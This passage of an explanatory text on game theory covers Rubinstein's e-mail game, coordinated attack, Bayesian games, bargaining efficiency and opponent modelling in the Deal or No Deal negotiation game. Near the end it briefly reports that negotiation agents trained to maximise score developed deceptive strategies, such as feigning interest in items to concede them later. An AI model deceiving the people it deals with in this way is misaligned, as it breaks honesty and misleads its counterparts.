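The counts are the observed histories in compressed form. A count of 2 stands for two signals saying "your computer has sent a message". Both players also need a signal that it is time to choose, and it must come at a fixed time, because its timing could otherwise reveal how long the exchange lasted.

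Rows in which a player has the same count belong to the same information set for that player. If we write each row as a pair of counts, player 1's information sets are {(0, 0)}, {(1, 0), (1, 1)}, {(2, 1), (2, 2)} and so on, and player 2's are {(0, 0), (1, 0)}, {(1, 1), (2, 1)} and so on. A player who has sent a message and heard nothing back can't tell whether the message or the reply was lost.

### Why the players never choose B

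When her count is 0, player 1 knows that the state is a, where B never gives her more than A, so we assume that she chooses A.

If player 2's count is 0, he has received no messages, so either the state is a, or it is b and the first message failed. A worked example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* sets the probability of state a at 0.51. With e = 0.01, the probability of state a given a count of 0 is 0.51/(0.51 + 0.49 × 0.01), or about 99%. Player 1 chooses A in that state, and player 2 would lose L by choosing B, so player 2 also chooses A.

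Now take player 1 at a count of 1. She knows that the state is b and would like both of them to choose B. But she has received no confirmation. Either her message failed, with probability pe, or it arrived and the confirmation failed, with probability p(1 − e)e. By Bayes' rule, the probability that her own message failed is

pe / (pe + p(1 − e)e) = 1/(2 − e)

This is always more than 1/2. Both explanations need exactly one failure, but the second also needs the first message to have got through. If her message failed, player 2's count is 0 and he chooses A. So even if he chooses B in the other case, B gives her on average at most

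(−L + (1 − e)M) / (2 − e)

This is negative, because L is larger than M. A gives her 0, so she chooses A.

Player 2 at a count of 1 knows that the state is b and that player 1 knows it too. His confirmation has gone unanswered. The probability that it failed is again 1/(2 − e), and if it did, player 1's count is 1 and she chooses A. So he chooses A as well. Player 1 at a count of 2 is in the same position with regard to player 2 at a count of 1, and the argument repeats at every higher count. The players never coordinate on B, however many messages get through. With e = 0.01, the computers send 100 messages on average in state b, counting the one that fails, but the players do no better than if they had no network and always chose A.

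The starting assumption is needed because these payoffs allow another equilibrium, in which both players choose B whatever they observe. Player 1 chooses B even when she knows that the state is a, because A would not help her against someone who chooses B. But in this equilibrium both players ignore the state, and player 1 makes a choice that can only hurt her if player 2 chooses anything other than B.

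### Common knowledge and public signals

If the state were common knowledge, both players choosing B in state b would be an equilibrium. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels of knowing what the other player knows, and after a hundred messages the players have only dozens. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes a discontinuity in which the prediction changes if the levels stop at any finite number.

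An event is common knowledge only if it holds at every history that can be reached by repeatedly moving between histories in the same information set, whichever player's it is. Suppose the counts are (2, 2). Player 1 thinks they might be (2, 1). At (2, 1), player 2 would think they might be (1, 1). At (1, 1), player 1 would think they might be (1, 0), and at (1, 0), player 2 would think they might be (0, 0), where the state is a. These steps lead back to state a however many messages are sent, so the players never have common knowledge that the state is not a.

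A single public observation would make confirmations unnecessary, for example if a loudspeaker announced state b to both players in the same room. Every e-mail is a private observation, and no finite number of e-mails has the same effect as a public observation.

Computer scientists have found similar results for games that never end. *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (2014) constructs games in which players with a common goal can succeed only if they attain common knowledge of the state at a particular history. But an algorithm can solve the game if the players regain common knowledge of the actual state infinitely often along every play.

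### Generals who follow orders and generals who don't

Rubinstein's game is closely related to an older puzzle, the coordinated attack problem. Two generals camp on opposite hills, with the enemy in the valley between them. The first general learns whether the enemy is unprepared. They win if both attack an unprepared enemy, and any other attack fails. They can communicate only through messengers, who may get lost or captured. Morris and Shin (1996), in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination*, distinguish several versions of this problem, which help to show which parts of Rubinstein's setting prevent coordination.

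In the original version, the generals must never attack a prepared enemy and never attack alone. If messages can be lost, no system of messages lets them attack. The second general cannot attack without a message, so the first cannot attack without confirmation that it arrived, and so on. This is less surprising than Rubinstein's result because the requirements allow no risk.

The puzzle almost disappears if the generals obey orders and accept a small risk. Suppose a joint victory is worth 1, a failed attack −L, and staying put 0. The enemy is prepared with probability δ, and each message is lost with probability e. When e is small enough, the best orders are for the first general to attack whenever the enemy is unprepared, and for the second to attack if he has received at least one message. With L = 10, δ = 0.1 and e = 0.01, the average payoff is 0.9 × (1 − 11 × 0.01), or about 0.80, compared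 with 0.90 under perfect communication.

The failure returns when each general decides for himself. The first general, hearing no confirmation, thinks his message was probably lost and prefers to stay in camp. The second anticipates this, and the induction runs as before. Morris and Shin's version requires only that e be smaller than δ, even if the enemy is probably unprepared. They find that the failure occurs only if the generals cannot commit to a plan in advance and their interests differ, in that each would rather have the other attack alone than do so himself.

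The second feature disappears if a lone attack is equally bad for both generals. The first general should then attack if he believes the second will attack with probability at least L/(2L + 1), which is 10/21 or about 48% for L = 10. With the original payoffs, the threshold was L/(L + 1), or about 91%. Without a confirmation, he believes that his message arrived with probability 0.99/1.99, just under 50%, so he now attacks even with the same automatic confirmations. Morris and Shin show more generally that when the generals share interests, any communication system has an equilibrium in which the attack happens with probability close to 1, provided the enemy is unprepared with high enough probability.

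### Why one message works better than many

The generals could also drop the confirmations. The first general sends one message, the second never replies, and both attack if the message arrives. The first general attacks without knowing whether it arrived, but he gives its arrival a probability of 99% and needs only 91% for following the plan to be in his interest.

Confirmations do harm here because silence becomes evidence that a message was lost. If the first general expects no reply, he stays 99% confident that his message arrived, but if he expects one and hears nothing, his confidence falls to just under 50%. With automatic confirmations, one of the generals always ends up waiting for a reply that doesn't come.

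We can explain this by measuring closeness to common knowledge differently, using common p-belief. An event is common p-belief when each player gives it a probability of p or more, each is at least that confident that all the players do so, and the same holds at every further level. (This p is unrelated to the probability of state b.) After the single message arrives, the generals have common 99%-belief that the enemy is unprepared. With automatic confirmations, they never have common p-belief of it for any p of 1/2 or more, no matter how many messengers get through. Counting levels of knowledge was therefore a poor measure, since infinitely many levels of 99% belief are more useful for attacking than only a hundred levels of knowledge.

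Common p-belief with p close to 1 is enough when the players have finitely many actions and would each strictly lose by departing from the equilibrium. It is not enough when they choose from a continuum. Morris and Shin send their generals home to meet somewhere on a street that runs from 0 to 1, with an open-air bar at 0 and a restaurant at 1. Both would like to meet at the bar in dry weather and at the restaurant in wet weather. One general sees the weather, and the other has a forecast that is wrong with a small probability e. Each wants to be close to where the other will be, so the first general's best spot in dry weather is an average of the second's two spots:

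x_dry = (1 − e) y_dry + e y_wet

The other three spots satisfy similar equations. Subtracting the wet equation from the dry one shows that the distance between the first general's two spots is 1 − 2e times the distance between the second's, and the second's distance is also 1 − 2e times the first's. Both distances must therefore be 0, so the generals go to the same place in all weathers, however accurate the forecast is.

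### Late messages and simultaneous action

Coordination can fail even when every message arrives. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, each message arrives either instantly or after a short delay, with probability 1/2 each. The generals have no synchronized clocks and cannot see the delay. They gain for every second that both attack, and a general who attacks alone loses L per second, with L larger than 1.

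Suppose the second general plans to attack y seconds after the message arrives. At y seconds after sending it, the first general thinks there is an even chance that the second is still waiting, so he prefers to wait for one more message delay. Now suppose the first general plans to attack x seconds after sending. The message may have arrived instantly, so the second general waits x seconds from its arrival to avoid attacking first. Therefore x must be greater than y, but y must equal x. No pair of waiting times satisfies both conditions, so in the only equilibrium neither general ever attacks.

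De Jonge's negotiators also face delays they can't see, but they have no trouble reaching a deal in equilibrium, because they don't have to act at the same moment and neither can end up bound to a deal alone. If an acceptance comes too late, both get their reservation values. This protection holds only while the rules bind both sides or neither. A seller who has to ship before knowing whether the acceptance arrived faces the same problem as the generals.

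### How far the result extends

In *Faulty Communication*, Morris (2000) finds that Rubinstein's conclusion also holds when messages are timed more realistically than in the automatic mail system, and when there are more than two players who meet in public but never all together. It may also hold when players decide for themselves whether to send a message. In 1993, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found the same pattern in games without messages, where two players each get a slightly noisy private signal of the payoffs. Morris and Shin consider this case more important for economics because people in a market often cannot choose what they see, whereas generals can choose a better way to communicate.

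The result can reverse if the players also receive private signals about what the other has observed, as in *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (2015). Suppose a general sees his messenger safely cross the first valley, where 95% of lost messengers disappear. If he then hears nothing, he would put the probability that the message failed at about 5% instead of 50%. With L = 10, that is low enough for him to attack if he expects the other general to attack on receiving the message. The induction then stops at its first unanswered message. The players may also refuse to act on the new signals, so they now have to coordinate on which information to use.

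### What people do

The induction also requires player 1, at a count of 50, to follow about a hundred steps of reasoning and to trust player 2 to follow almost as many. In *Logical Omniscience at the Laboratory*, Bayer and Renou (2008) found that their subjects could manage about two or three steps of iterated reasoning, and considered this much better than earlier work had suggested.

Players who stop that early can do well in the e-mail game. Suppose both choose B whenever their own count is at least 2. When the state is b and e = 0.01, they both choose B 97% of the time. About 1% of the time, the third message fails and player 1 chooses B alone. If L is not enormous, both earn far more on average than perfect reasoners would. The rule is not an equilibrium, because player 1 would do better to switch to A at a count of exactly 2. However, she has to take one more step of reasoning to notice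 this. Camerer's *Behavioral Game Theory* places the e-mail game among games "in which iterated reasoning decreases payoffs".

Limited reasoning can also make people too willing to coordinate. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) reports experiments with a simpler game in which two people share knowledge to some finite depth but never have common knowledge. The game's designers wanted to avoid the long exchange of messages in Rubinstein's version, which they thought made it hard to follow. Participants tried to coordinate as soon as they shared any knowledge, and did not seem to distinguish moderately deep shared knowledge from common knowledge. Rubinstein's players do nearly the opposite. Coordinating this readily is worthwhile when failure is rare and does little harm, as in the 97% example, but a participant who attempts risky coordination at a shallow depth may well end up acting alone.

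## Haggling over a price when the seller does not know the buyer's value

Unlike the negotiators in De Jonge's network model, who know what every deal is worth to the other side, a seller haggling over a carpet or a used car usually doesn't know how much the buyer would pay. Such a seller has incomplete information. An observation function can't describe this directly, because it only records what a player has seen of the play so far. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, solved this by representing the buyer's unknown payoffs as a past move.

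### From an unknown value to an unseen move

Game theorists had made little progress with incomplete information because it seemed to lead to an infinite regress. The seller's price depends on what she expects the buyer's value to be. The buyer's answer depends on what he thinks she expects, so her price also depends on what she thinks he thinks she expects. Writing this out takes a probability distribution over values, then a distribution over such distributions, and so on.

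Harsanyi adds a move at the start of the game, in which nature draws the buyer's value from a distribution that both players know. Only the buyer observes the result. The seller now doesn't know a past move, like a poker player who hasn't seen her opponent's card, so the game has complete but imperfect information. This removes the regress of beliefs about beliefs, because each player can calculate the other's beliefs from the shared distribution.

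Harsanyi calls a player's private information his type, and the converted game a Bayesian game. A type can cover more than payoffs. In his example of two firms competing on price, nature draws each firm's costs and finances, and also how much each firm knows about the other. A firm can therefore be unsure how much its rival knows about it. Types can also cover uncertainty about which actions a player has. If the seller doesn't know whether the buyer can take some action, the game can include that action for every type of buyer, but with a payoff so bad for some types that they would never use it. The legal actions are then the same at every history in an information set, as required.

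Harsanyi admits that the conversion is unrealistic in one way, because the buyer seems to exist for a moment before he learns his own value. It is more natural to imagine that chance picks the buyer from a population in which some people would pay more than others. Reinhard Selten suggested to him another version, in which each type is a separate player and a lottery determines which of them takes part, so a game with one seller and two types of buyer has three players. When everyone shares the same distribution, the choice between these versions makes no real difference.

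### The two observation functions

In a small example game, the buyer's value is 3 or 1 with equal chance, and the seller's cost is 0. She names a price, and the buyer says yes or no. If he says no, she names a second price, and he answers again. Gains in the second round count half for both players because they come later. In the table, v is the buyer's value, p the first price and q the second.

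| History h | To move | Seller has seen, f_S(h) | Buyer has seen, f_B(h) | Payoffs (seller, buyer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | nature | empty | empty | |
| (v) | seller | (start) | (v) | |
| (v, p) | buyer | (start, p) | (v, p) | |
| (v, p, yes) | game over | (start, p, yes) | (v, p, yes) | p, v − p |
| (v, p, no) | seller | (start, p, no) | (v, p, no) | |
| (v, p, no, q) | buyer | (start, p, no, q) | (v, p, no, q) | |
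| (v, p, no, q, yes) | game over | (start, p, no, q, yes) | (v, p, no, q, yes) | q/2, (v − q)/2 |
| (v, p, no, q, no) | game over | (start, p, no, q, no) | (v, p, no, q, no) | 0, 0 |

The buyer sees the full history, so each of his information sets contains one history, while each of the seller's contains two. Her first is {(3), (1)}, and after the buyer refuses a price p, her information set is {(3, p, no), (1, p, no)}. She learns from the signal "start" that nature has moved and that it is her turn. She may never learn the buyer's value v, but she always knows her own payoff, because it depends only on the price and the buyer's answer.

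### Solving the game by hand

We solve for the second price first. Let m be the probability the seller assigns, after a refusal, to the buyer's value being 3. A price of 1 sells to both types of buyer and earns 1, while a price of 3 sells only to the high type and earns 3m on average. Delay halves both amounts, so it doesn't affect the comparison. She therefore asks 3 if m is above 1/3 and 1 if it is below, and she is indifferent if m is exactly 1/3. We assume that a buyer who is indifferent at these final prices accepts, since the seller could otherwise win him over by asking slightly less.

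Now consider a high buyer who hears the first price. If he expects the next price to be 1, a refusal is worth half of 3 − 1 to him, which is 1. Accepting 2 is also worth 1, so 2 is the most he will pay at once. The low buyer refuses 2. A refusal therefore reveals that the value is 1, and the seller then asks 1, as the high buyer expected. Her average earnings are

1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 1/2 × 1 = 1.25

The buyer has no reason to depart from this. A high buyer who refuses 2 to pass as a low one gets the same payoff of 1 a round later, and a low buyer who accepts 2 loses 1. If the seller asks 3 after the refusal, she sells nothing, because a high buyer would already have accepted 2.

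Opening at 3 is more tempting for her. But the high buyer can't accept 3 for certain, because a refusal would then reveal a low value, her next price would be 1, and he would do better to wait. What he can do is accept half the time. Of all buyers, a quarter are then high ones who refused and a half are low ones, so m is exactly 1/3 and she can ask 3 again. She sells to a quarter of all buyers at once and to another quarter a round later, for 3/4 + 3/8 = 1.125. (At a price of exactly 3 the high buyer gains nothing either way, so he could also accept less often, and she would earn even less.)

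| First price | High buyer's answer | Probability of value 3 after a refusal | Second price | Seller's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accepts, as does the low buyer | no refusal expected | | 1 |
| 2 | accepts | 0 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 2.8 | accepts half the time | 1/3 | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 3 | 1.075 |
| 3 | accepts half the time | 1/3 | 3 | 1.125 |
| above 3 | refuses | 1/2 | 3 | 0.75 |

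If the seller could see the buyer's value, she would charge exactly that and earn 2 on average. If she could commit to a single price of 3, she would earn 1.5, because the high buyer would have nothing to wait for. Without commitment, she will want to cut the price as soon as the buyer refuses, and he knows this. Having a second chance to sell lowers her average earnings by 0.25, to 1.25. The buyer gains more than she loses, because a high buyer now keeps 1 instead of nothing. Together they realize 1.75 of the possible 2, compared with 1.5 under commitment. The missing 0.25 is lost because the low buyer buys later.

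### Beliefs after a price that should not occur

This game also has Nash equilibria that rest on empty threats. In one, the high buyer refuses any first price above 1, and the seller would answer a refusal by asking 3. She then does best to open at 1, which both types accept. The high buyer's threat is empty because, if she did ask 2, he would get 1 by accepting and nothing by refusing. Subgame perfection can't rule out this equilibrium, because the rest of the game after she asks a high buyer for 2 is not a subgame, since her next information set also contains a history with a low buyer.

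Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, require instead that a player's decision at every information set be optimal for the rest of the game, given the player's belief there. This condition, called sequential rationality, applies even at information sets that players would not reach by following their strategies, so a solution has to list the players' beliefs as well as their strategies. Game theorists call such a pair an assessment.

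In equilibrium the seller opens by asking 2, so the observed history (start, 2.8, no) never occurs, and Bayes' rule gives 0/0 for her belief there. That belief still matters. If a refusal of 2.8 would convince her that the value is 3, she would ask 3 next, so the high buyer would accept 2.8 at once. Opening at 2.8 would then earn her 1.4 on average, which is more than the 1.25 she earns by opening at 2, so opening at 2 would no longer be her best choice. Odd beliefs of this kind did little harm in Kuhn poker, but here they can make the equilibrium fail.

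In a sequential equilibrium, the beliefs must be the limit of those that Bayes' rule gives when players make mistakes, as the mistakes become ever rarer. The mistakes give every possible action at least a tiny probability, so every history can occur and Bayes' rule always works. (The definition is for finite games, so prices would have to be in, say, whole cents.) The seller can't see the buyer's value, so she is equally likely to ask 2.8 by mistake whether it is 3 or 1. The probability of a high value therefore stays at 1/2 until he answers. A high buyer refuses 2.8 half the time and a low buyer always does, so after a refusal the seller must believe that the buyer's value is high with probability 1/3.

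The test doesn't always give a definite answer. Both types of buyer should accept a price of 0.5, so a refusal would be a mistake. The seller should conclude that the value is 1 if low buyers make this mistake far more often than high ones, and 3 if high buyers make it far more often. Any belief in between is also possible. Her belief makes no difference here, because her next price would be at least 1 whatever she believes, and both types would rather pay 0.5 now.

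Perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a looser standard with several versions. All of them require sequential rationality, and Bayes' rule wherever the strategies lead with positive probability. The weakest version doesn't restrict other beliefs, so it would let the seller believe anything after a refusal of 2.8. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman, 2026) uses a version by Giacomo Bonanno. It must be possible to rank all histories by plausibility so that players choose exactly those actions that don't make a history less plausible, and give positive probability to exactly the most plausible histories in each information set. This limits what a player may rule out, but it doesn't determine the exact probabilities after an unexpected move, so it doesn't require the figure of 1/3. Konicki and colleagues prefer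 this version because a program can check it more easily than the test with mistakes, and they give an algorithm that finds such equilibria in two-player games.

In the price game, all these standards lead to the same outcome. The seller can always secure almost 1.25 by opening just below 2 and then asking 1, because neither buyer type's answer depends on her beliefs. If she opened above 2 in equilibrium, Bayes' rule would apply to the refusals, and she would earn at most 1.125.

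### When both values are private

The loss of 0.25 in the price game was avoidable. The seller's cost is 0 and the buyer's value is at least 1, so any fixed price between 0 and 1 would have produced an immediate sale. This is no longer possible if each side has a private value and there may be nothing to gain from a trade.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, consider one seller, one buyer and one object. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in an interval that overlaps the other's. They show that no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the two trade whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's, unless an outsider subsidizes them or someone has to take part despite expecting to lose.

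The theorem covers every protocol, including alternating offers, sealed bids and any number of rounds, because of the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any protocol, a mediator could ask both sides for their values in confidence, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and impose the result. Neither side could gain by lying, because it could then have gained by acting on the false value in the original game, which equilibrium rules out. So if some protocol achieved full efficiency, a mediator could achieve it too, with both sides willing to report honestly, and it is enough to show that no mediator can do this.

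In the standard example, the buyer's and seller's values are both uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If they traded whenever the buyer's value was higher, their combined gain would average 1/6. A mediator can achieve this by charging the buyer the seller's reported value and paying the seller the buyer's reported value. Neither can then improve his own price by lying, but the mediator has to cover the difference, which also averages 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would be enough, so the subsidy must equal the whole average gain from trade.

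Without a subsidy, honesty and voluntary participation imply that in this example the two values must differ by at least 1/2 on average in the trades that take place. If all worthwhile trades took place, the average difference would be only 1/3. Some trades with small gains therefore have to fail. The best possible rule lets the two trade only if the buyer's value is higher by at least 1/4. The difference d between the values has density 1 − d for d between 0 and 1, so the expected gain is

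∫ d(1 − d) dd from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64

This is about 84% of the possible 1/6, although only 9 in 16 of the worthwhile trades happen.

Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already found a simple game that reaches this limit. The buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. In one equilibrium, a seller with value s writes 2s/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value b writes 2b/3 + 1/12. If s = 0.4 and b = 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, even though any price between 0.4 and 0.6 would have suited both.

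The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* slightly overstates the result when it calls the failure of efficient trade "a fully general property". Myerson and Satterthwaite give an exception in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. Trade is worthwhile only when the seller's value is 1 and the buyer's is 3, and at a fixed price of 2 they will always trade in that case. The theorem applies again if all the values between each trader's two possible values also have some small probability.

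It also does not show how large the loss can be. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any independent distributions of the two values, the best mechanism achieves at least half of the possible gains. Some distributions come arbitrarily close to this bound. Earlier work had only shown that the worst case was between 32% and 74%.

### Haggling over used cars

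These limits apply to the best possible bargaining, and actual bargaining may be worse. In *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, Larsen (2020) measured how much worse it is in American wholesale used-car auctions, where dealers buy from other dealers and from companies such as banks and rental firms. The seller sets a secret reserve price. If the highest bid falls short of it, the highest bidder may haggle. The auction house phones the seller, who can accept the bid, end the talks or make a counteroffer. It then phones the buyer with any counteroffer. The data cover about 265,000 successful and failed attempts to sell a car at six auction houses between 2007 and 2010. In the sample of cars sold by dealers, three-quarters of all attempts ended with the seller's first answer.

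Larsen could not observe anyone's value, so he inferred the distribution of buyers' values from the auction bids and limits on sellers' values from their first answers. A seller who accepts a bid values the car at no more than that bid, and one who walks away values it at no less. This method works without knowing which equilibrium the traders were playing, which is useful because games with offers, counteroffers and two private values have many equilibria, but it gives ranges rather than single numbers.

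| | Cars sold by dealers | Cars sold by companies |
|---|---|---|
| Share of possible gains lost | 17–23% | 12–20% |
| Share of failed talks in which the buyer valued the car more | 49–64% | 58–69% |

The talks failed about 35% of the time. For cars sold by dealers, failed talks in which the buyer valued the car more than the seller did cost the two sides between $422 and $1,139 per negotiation on average. Almost all of this loss was avoidable, since the best possible mechanism would have lost only $9 to $59 compared with full efficiency. Its loss would have been small because most sellers valued their cars well below what the buyers would pay, and the trades it missed would have brought small gains.

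So the theorem of Myerson and Satterthwaite holds in this market but explains little of the loss. Larsen suggests that offers and counteroffers may be an inefficient way to bargain, or that the traders may have settled into a bad equilibrium. Private values are still the underlying cause, since traders who knew each other's values would have little reason to let a good deal fail. The auction also reduces the loss by selecting the keenest buyer. Larsen estimates that if sellers haggled with a random bidder instead, 39–45% of the possible gains would be lost.

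For comparison, Larsen cites a study of ransom negotiations with pirates that finds a loss of 14%. That study assumes that only one side has private information, as in our price game. In some laboratory experiments, by contrast, people who could talk to each other did better than the theoretical limit. *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information* (Larsen and Zhang, 2021), a follow-up on the used-car market, compares what each side earned with what it would have earned by making a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. By this measure, buyers and sellers had about equal bargaining power on average, but manufacturers selling cars had much more than the dealers who bought from them.

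### Do the players have to agree on the probabilities?

Harsanyi's conversion needs a distribution that all players know, now usually called a common prior. In the price game, it must be common knowledge that the buyer's value is 3 with probability 1/2. Nau (1992), in *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information*, describes such players as behaving "as though they had been jointly drawn at random from populations" whose make-up everyone knows. This is true of hands dealt from a poker deck, but not of a stranger who walks into a carpet shop. If a probability is just one person's degree of belief, two people with different experience have no obvious reason to start from the same probability.

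The seller's best opening price depends on the probability that the buyer's value is high. She should open at 1 if that probability is below 1/3, at 2 if it is between 1/3 and 5/9, and at 3 if it is above 5/9. Suppose she puts it at 60%, but the buyer thinks they both put it at 50%. She opens at 3 and expects a high buyer to accept two-thirds of the time, which would earn her 1.5 on average. But he accepts only half the time, because that is the right rate if she starts from 50%. By her own probabilities, she then earns an average of 1.35, less than the 1.4 she would have earned by opening at 2. Both have reasoned correctly from their own beliefs, but the result is not an equilibrium.

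Harsanyi anticipated the objection. He interprets the distribution as the view of an outside observer who knows only what all the players know. His 1968 paper *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III* argues that an analyst should use a common prior unless there are special reasons not to. It also points out that some disagreements are only apparent. If the seller says 60% because she has noticed the buyer's expensive watch, that observation belongs in the description of her type, and the two may well agree on the probabilities before anyone saw the watch. This resolves disagreements that come from different information, but not those between people who have the same information and still judge differently.

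For those cases, Harsanyi could use Selten's version of the game, which treats each type as a separate player. Each type can then have its own probabilities for the types it might face, and these need not come from a single distribution. Mertens and Zamir later showed in *Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information* that Nash equilibria are well defined without a common prior, and that with one they are the same as those of Harsanyi's game with a lottery. So the theory doesn't strictly need a common prior, but dropping it makes predictions harder. The analyst then has to specify what every type believes about every other, and with enough freedom in choosing those beliefs, can explain almost any behavior.

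Robert Wilson raised a more practical objection, which Larsen considers as a possible reason why real haggling falls short of the best mechanism. The designer and both traders would have to know how the values are distributed to run that mechanism, and the traders would have to understand why honesty is in their interest. Anyone can follow the rules of offers and counteroffers without such knowledge.

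A fixed price also works without a common prior. Each side says whether it would trade at that price, and an honest answer is best whatever the other side's value or beliefs. Liu and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Hagerty and Rogerson that, under some technical conditions, fixed prices, possibly chosen at random, are the only mechanisms in which honesty is always best in this sense, nobody ends up worse off, and no money enters or leaves. In the uniform example, a price of 1/2 leads to a trade a quarter of the time, with an average gain of 1/2 per trade. The overall average gain is 1/8, or 75% of the possible gains, compared with 84% for the best mechanism that relies on a common prior.

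## Dividing items when each side's valuations are private

When two people haggle over a price, every dollar one gains comes from the other. Dividing several kinds of items leaves more room for a deal that is good for both, because each side can give up what it values least in return for what it values most. But to find such a deal, each side has to learn what the other wants, and each has a reason to hide its own preferences.

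### Deal or No Deal

In 2017, Mike Lewis and four co-authors introduced a small game of this kind, Deal or No Deal, and used it to train a neural network to negotiate in English. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* that the network first imitated human dialogues and then practised to score points.

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search with Generative Models* (Li, Lanctot and colleagues, 2023) treats dividing items under private valuations as a game tree with hidden information. Nature draws a pool of five to seven items (books, hats and balls), which both players see, and gives each player a private value for each kind of item. The whole pool is worth 10 to each player. Every kind of item is worth something to at least one player, and at least one kind is worth something to both. The players then take turns proposing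 a split, with up to five turns each. If they agree, each scores the total value of the items they receive, and otherwise both score 0.

With c for the pool, v_1 and v_2 for the valuations, and x and y for the first two proposals, the observation functions begin like this:

| History h | To move | f_1(h) | f_2(h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | nature | empty | empty |
| (c, v_1, v_2) | player 1 | (c, v_1) | (c, v_2) |
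| (c, v_1, v_2, x) | player 2 | (c, v_1, x) | (c, v_2, x) |
| (c, v_1, v_2, x, y) | player 1 | (c, v_1, x, y) | (c, v_2, x, y) |
| (c, v_1, v_2, x, accept) | game over | (c, v_1, x, accept) | (c, v_2, x, accept) |

The valuations work like the cards in Kuhn poker and the proposals like the bets. There is no showdown, so the players never see each other's valuations, but each can calculate their own score. Each different sequence of proposals leads to a different information set, and Li and colleagues estimate that player 1 has about 13 trillion of them. But each set is small because its histories differ only in the other player's valuation.

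Suppose the pool contains one book, two hats and three balls, and all values are whole numbers. The values of a book, a hat and a ball must then satisfy

book + 2 × hat + 3 × ball = 10

The 14 solutions, written in the order book-hat-ball, are 10-0-0, 8-1-0, 6-2-0, 4-3-0, 2-4-0, 0-5-0, 7-0-1, 5-1-1, 3-2-1, 1-3-1, 4-0-2, 2-1-2, 0-2-2 and 1-0-3.

How many of these player 1 has to consider depends on her own valuation. If hers is 1-3-1, she values every kind of item, so the rules allow player 2 any of the 14. If hers is 10-0-0, she values only books. Player 2 must then value hats and balls, because each kind of item must have value to at least one player, and also books, because both players must value at least one kind in common. Only 5-1-1, 3-2-1, 1-3-1 and 2-1-2 meet these conditions. The two valuations are therefore not independent, unlike the buyer's and seller's values in Myerson and Satterthwaite's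 theorem.

### What two proposals reveal

Suppose player 1's valuation is 1-3-1 and she considers all 14 valuations of player 2 equally likely. To learn anything from his proposals, she needs an assumption about how he makes them. She assumes that he first asks for a share worth the full 10 to him, then for one worth at least 7, and that he picks at random if several shares qualify.

Player 2 first asks for the book and all three balls, leaving player 1 the hats. This is worth 10 to him only if hats are worth nothing to him, which leaves four valuations that are not equally likely. With 7-0-1, 4-0-2 or 1-0-3, he needs the book and all the balls but could have asked for zero, one or two hats, so he makes this proposal with probability 1/3. With 10-0-0, he needs only the book and could have asked for any number of hats and balls, so he makes it with probability 1/12.

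Next he asks for the book and one ball. That share is worth only 6 to him if his valuation is 4-0-2, and 4 if it is 1-0-3, so player 1 rules out both valuations. Each of the other two valuations gives him 12 qualifying proposals, so the ratio between them stays the same.

| Player 2's valuation | At the start | After his first proposal | After his second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-0-1 | 1/14 | 4/13 | 4/5 |
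| 10-0-0 | 1/14 | 1/13 | 1/5 |
| 4-0-2 | 1/14 | 4/13 | 0 |
| 1-0-3 | 1/14 | 4/13 | 0 |
| each of the other ten | 1/14 | 0 | 0 |

Player 2's last proposal would give Player 1 two hats and two balls, worth 8 to her. She now knows she can try for the third ball as well, which would bring her total to 9. He would keep the book, which is worth 7 or 10 to him, so by her assumption he could have proposed this split himself.

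### When the assumption is wrong

Researchers in automated negotiation call this opponent modelling. In the example, it goes wrong if player 2's valuation is really 4-0-2 and he concedes faster than player 1 assumes. She has given the true valuation a probability of 0, and no later evidence can change that, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability, and zero times anything is zero. She offers him the book alone, which is worth 4 to him. If he refuses and time runs out, both get nothing. If he accepts, their scores add up to 13, but agreeing to his first proposal would have given them a total of 16.

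Player 1 could protect herself by assuming that player 2 occasionally makes a proposal that doesn't fit the rule. No valuation's probability would then drop to exactly 0, though she would learn more slowly.

A cruder method is to count how often the other side asks for each kind of item. Player 2 asked for the book twice, for three balls and then one, and never for a hat, so he probably values the book most and hats least. This needs no assumption about how fast he concedes, but it can't distinguish 7-0-1 from 4-0-2. It also relies on him asking for what he wants. If he knows player 1 is counting, he can ask for hats he doesn't value and later "give them up" in return for something else. *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda, 2026) notes that Lewis's agents, which learned to maximize their score, developed deceptive strategies.

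When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can also use the other's past actions to predict the next one. In fictitious play, a player who has seen the opponent take an action k times in t − 1 earlier games expects it again with probability k/(t − 1) and chooses the best reply. Although this method assumes the opponent's strategy is fixed, Liu and colleagues point out that it can still work when the strategy changes. In simple games where both sides choose at once, a player who adds the right amount of random noise to the replies will, over a long series, do almost as well on average as the best single strategy in hindsight.

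Li and colleagues measured the cost of wrong beliefs in Deal or No Deal itself. Their program plans each move by guessing the other side's valuation, playing the game forward from there, and repeating this many times with new guesses. They changed only the source of the guesses:

- the true valuation, which a real player could not know
- the exact probabilities from Bayes' rule
- a neural network that learns to predict valuations from past games
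- all legal valuations with equal probability
- always the same entry in a database of games, the first or the last that the rules allow

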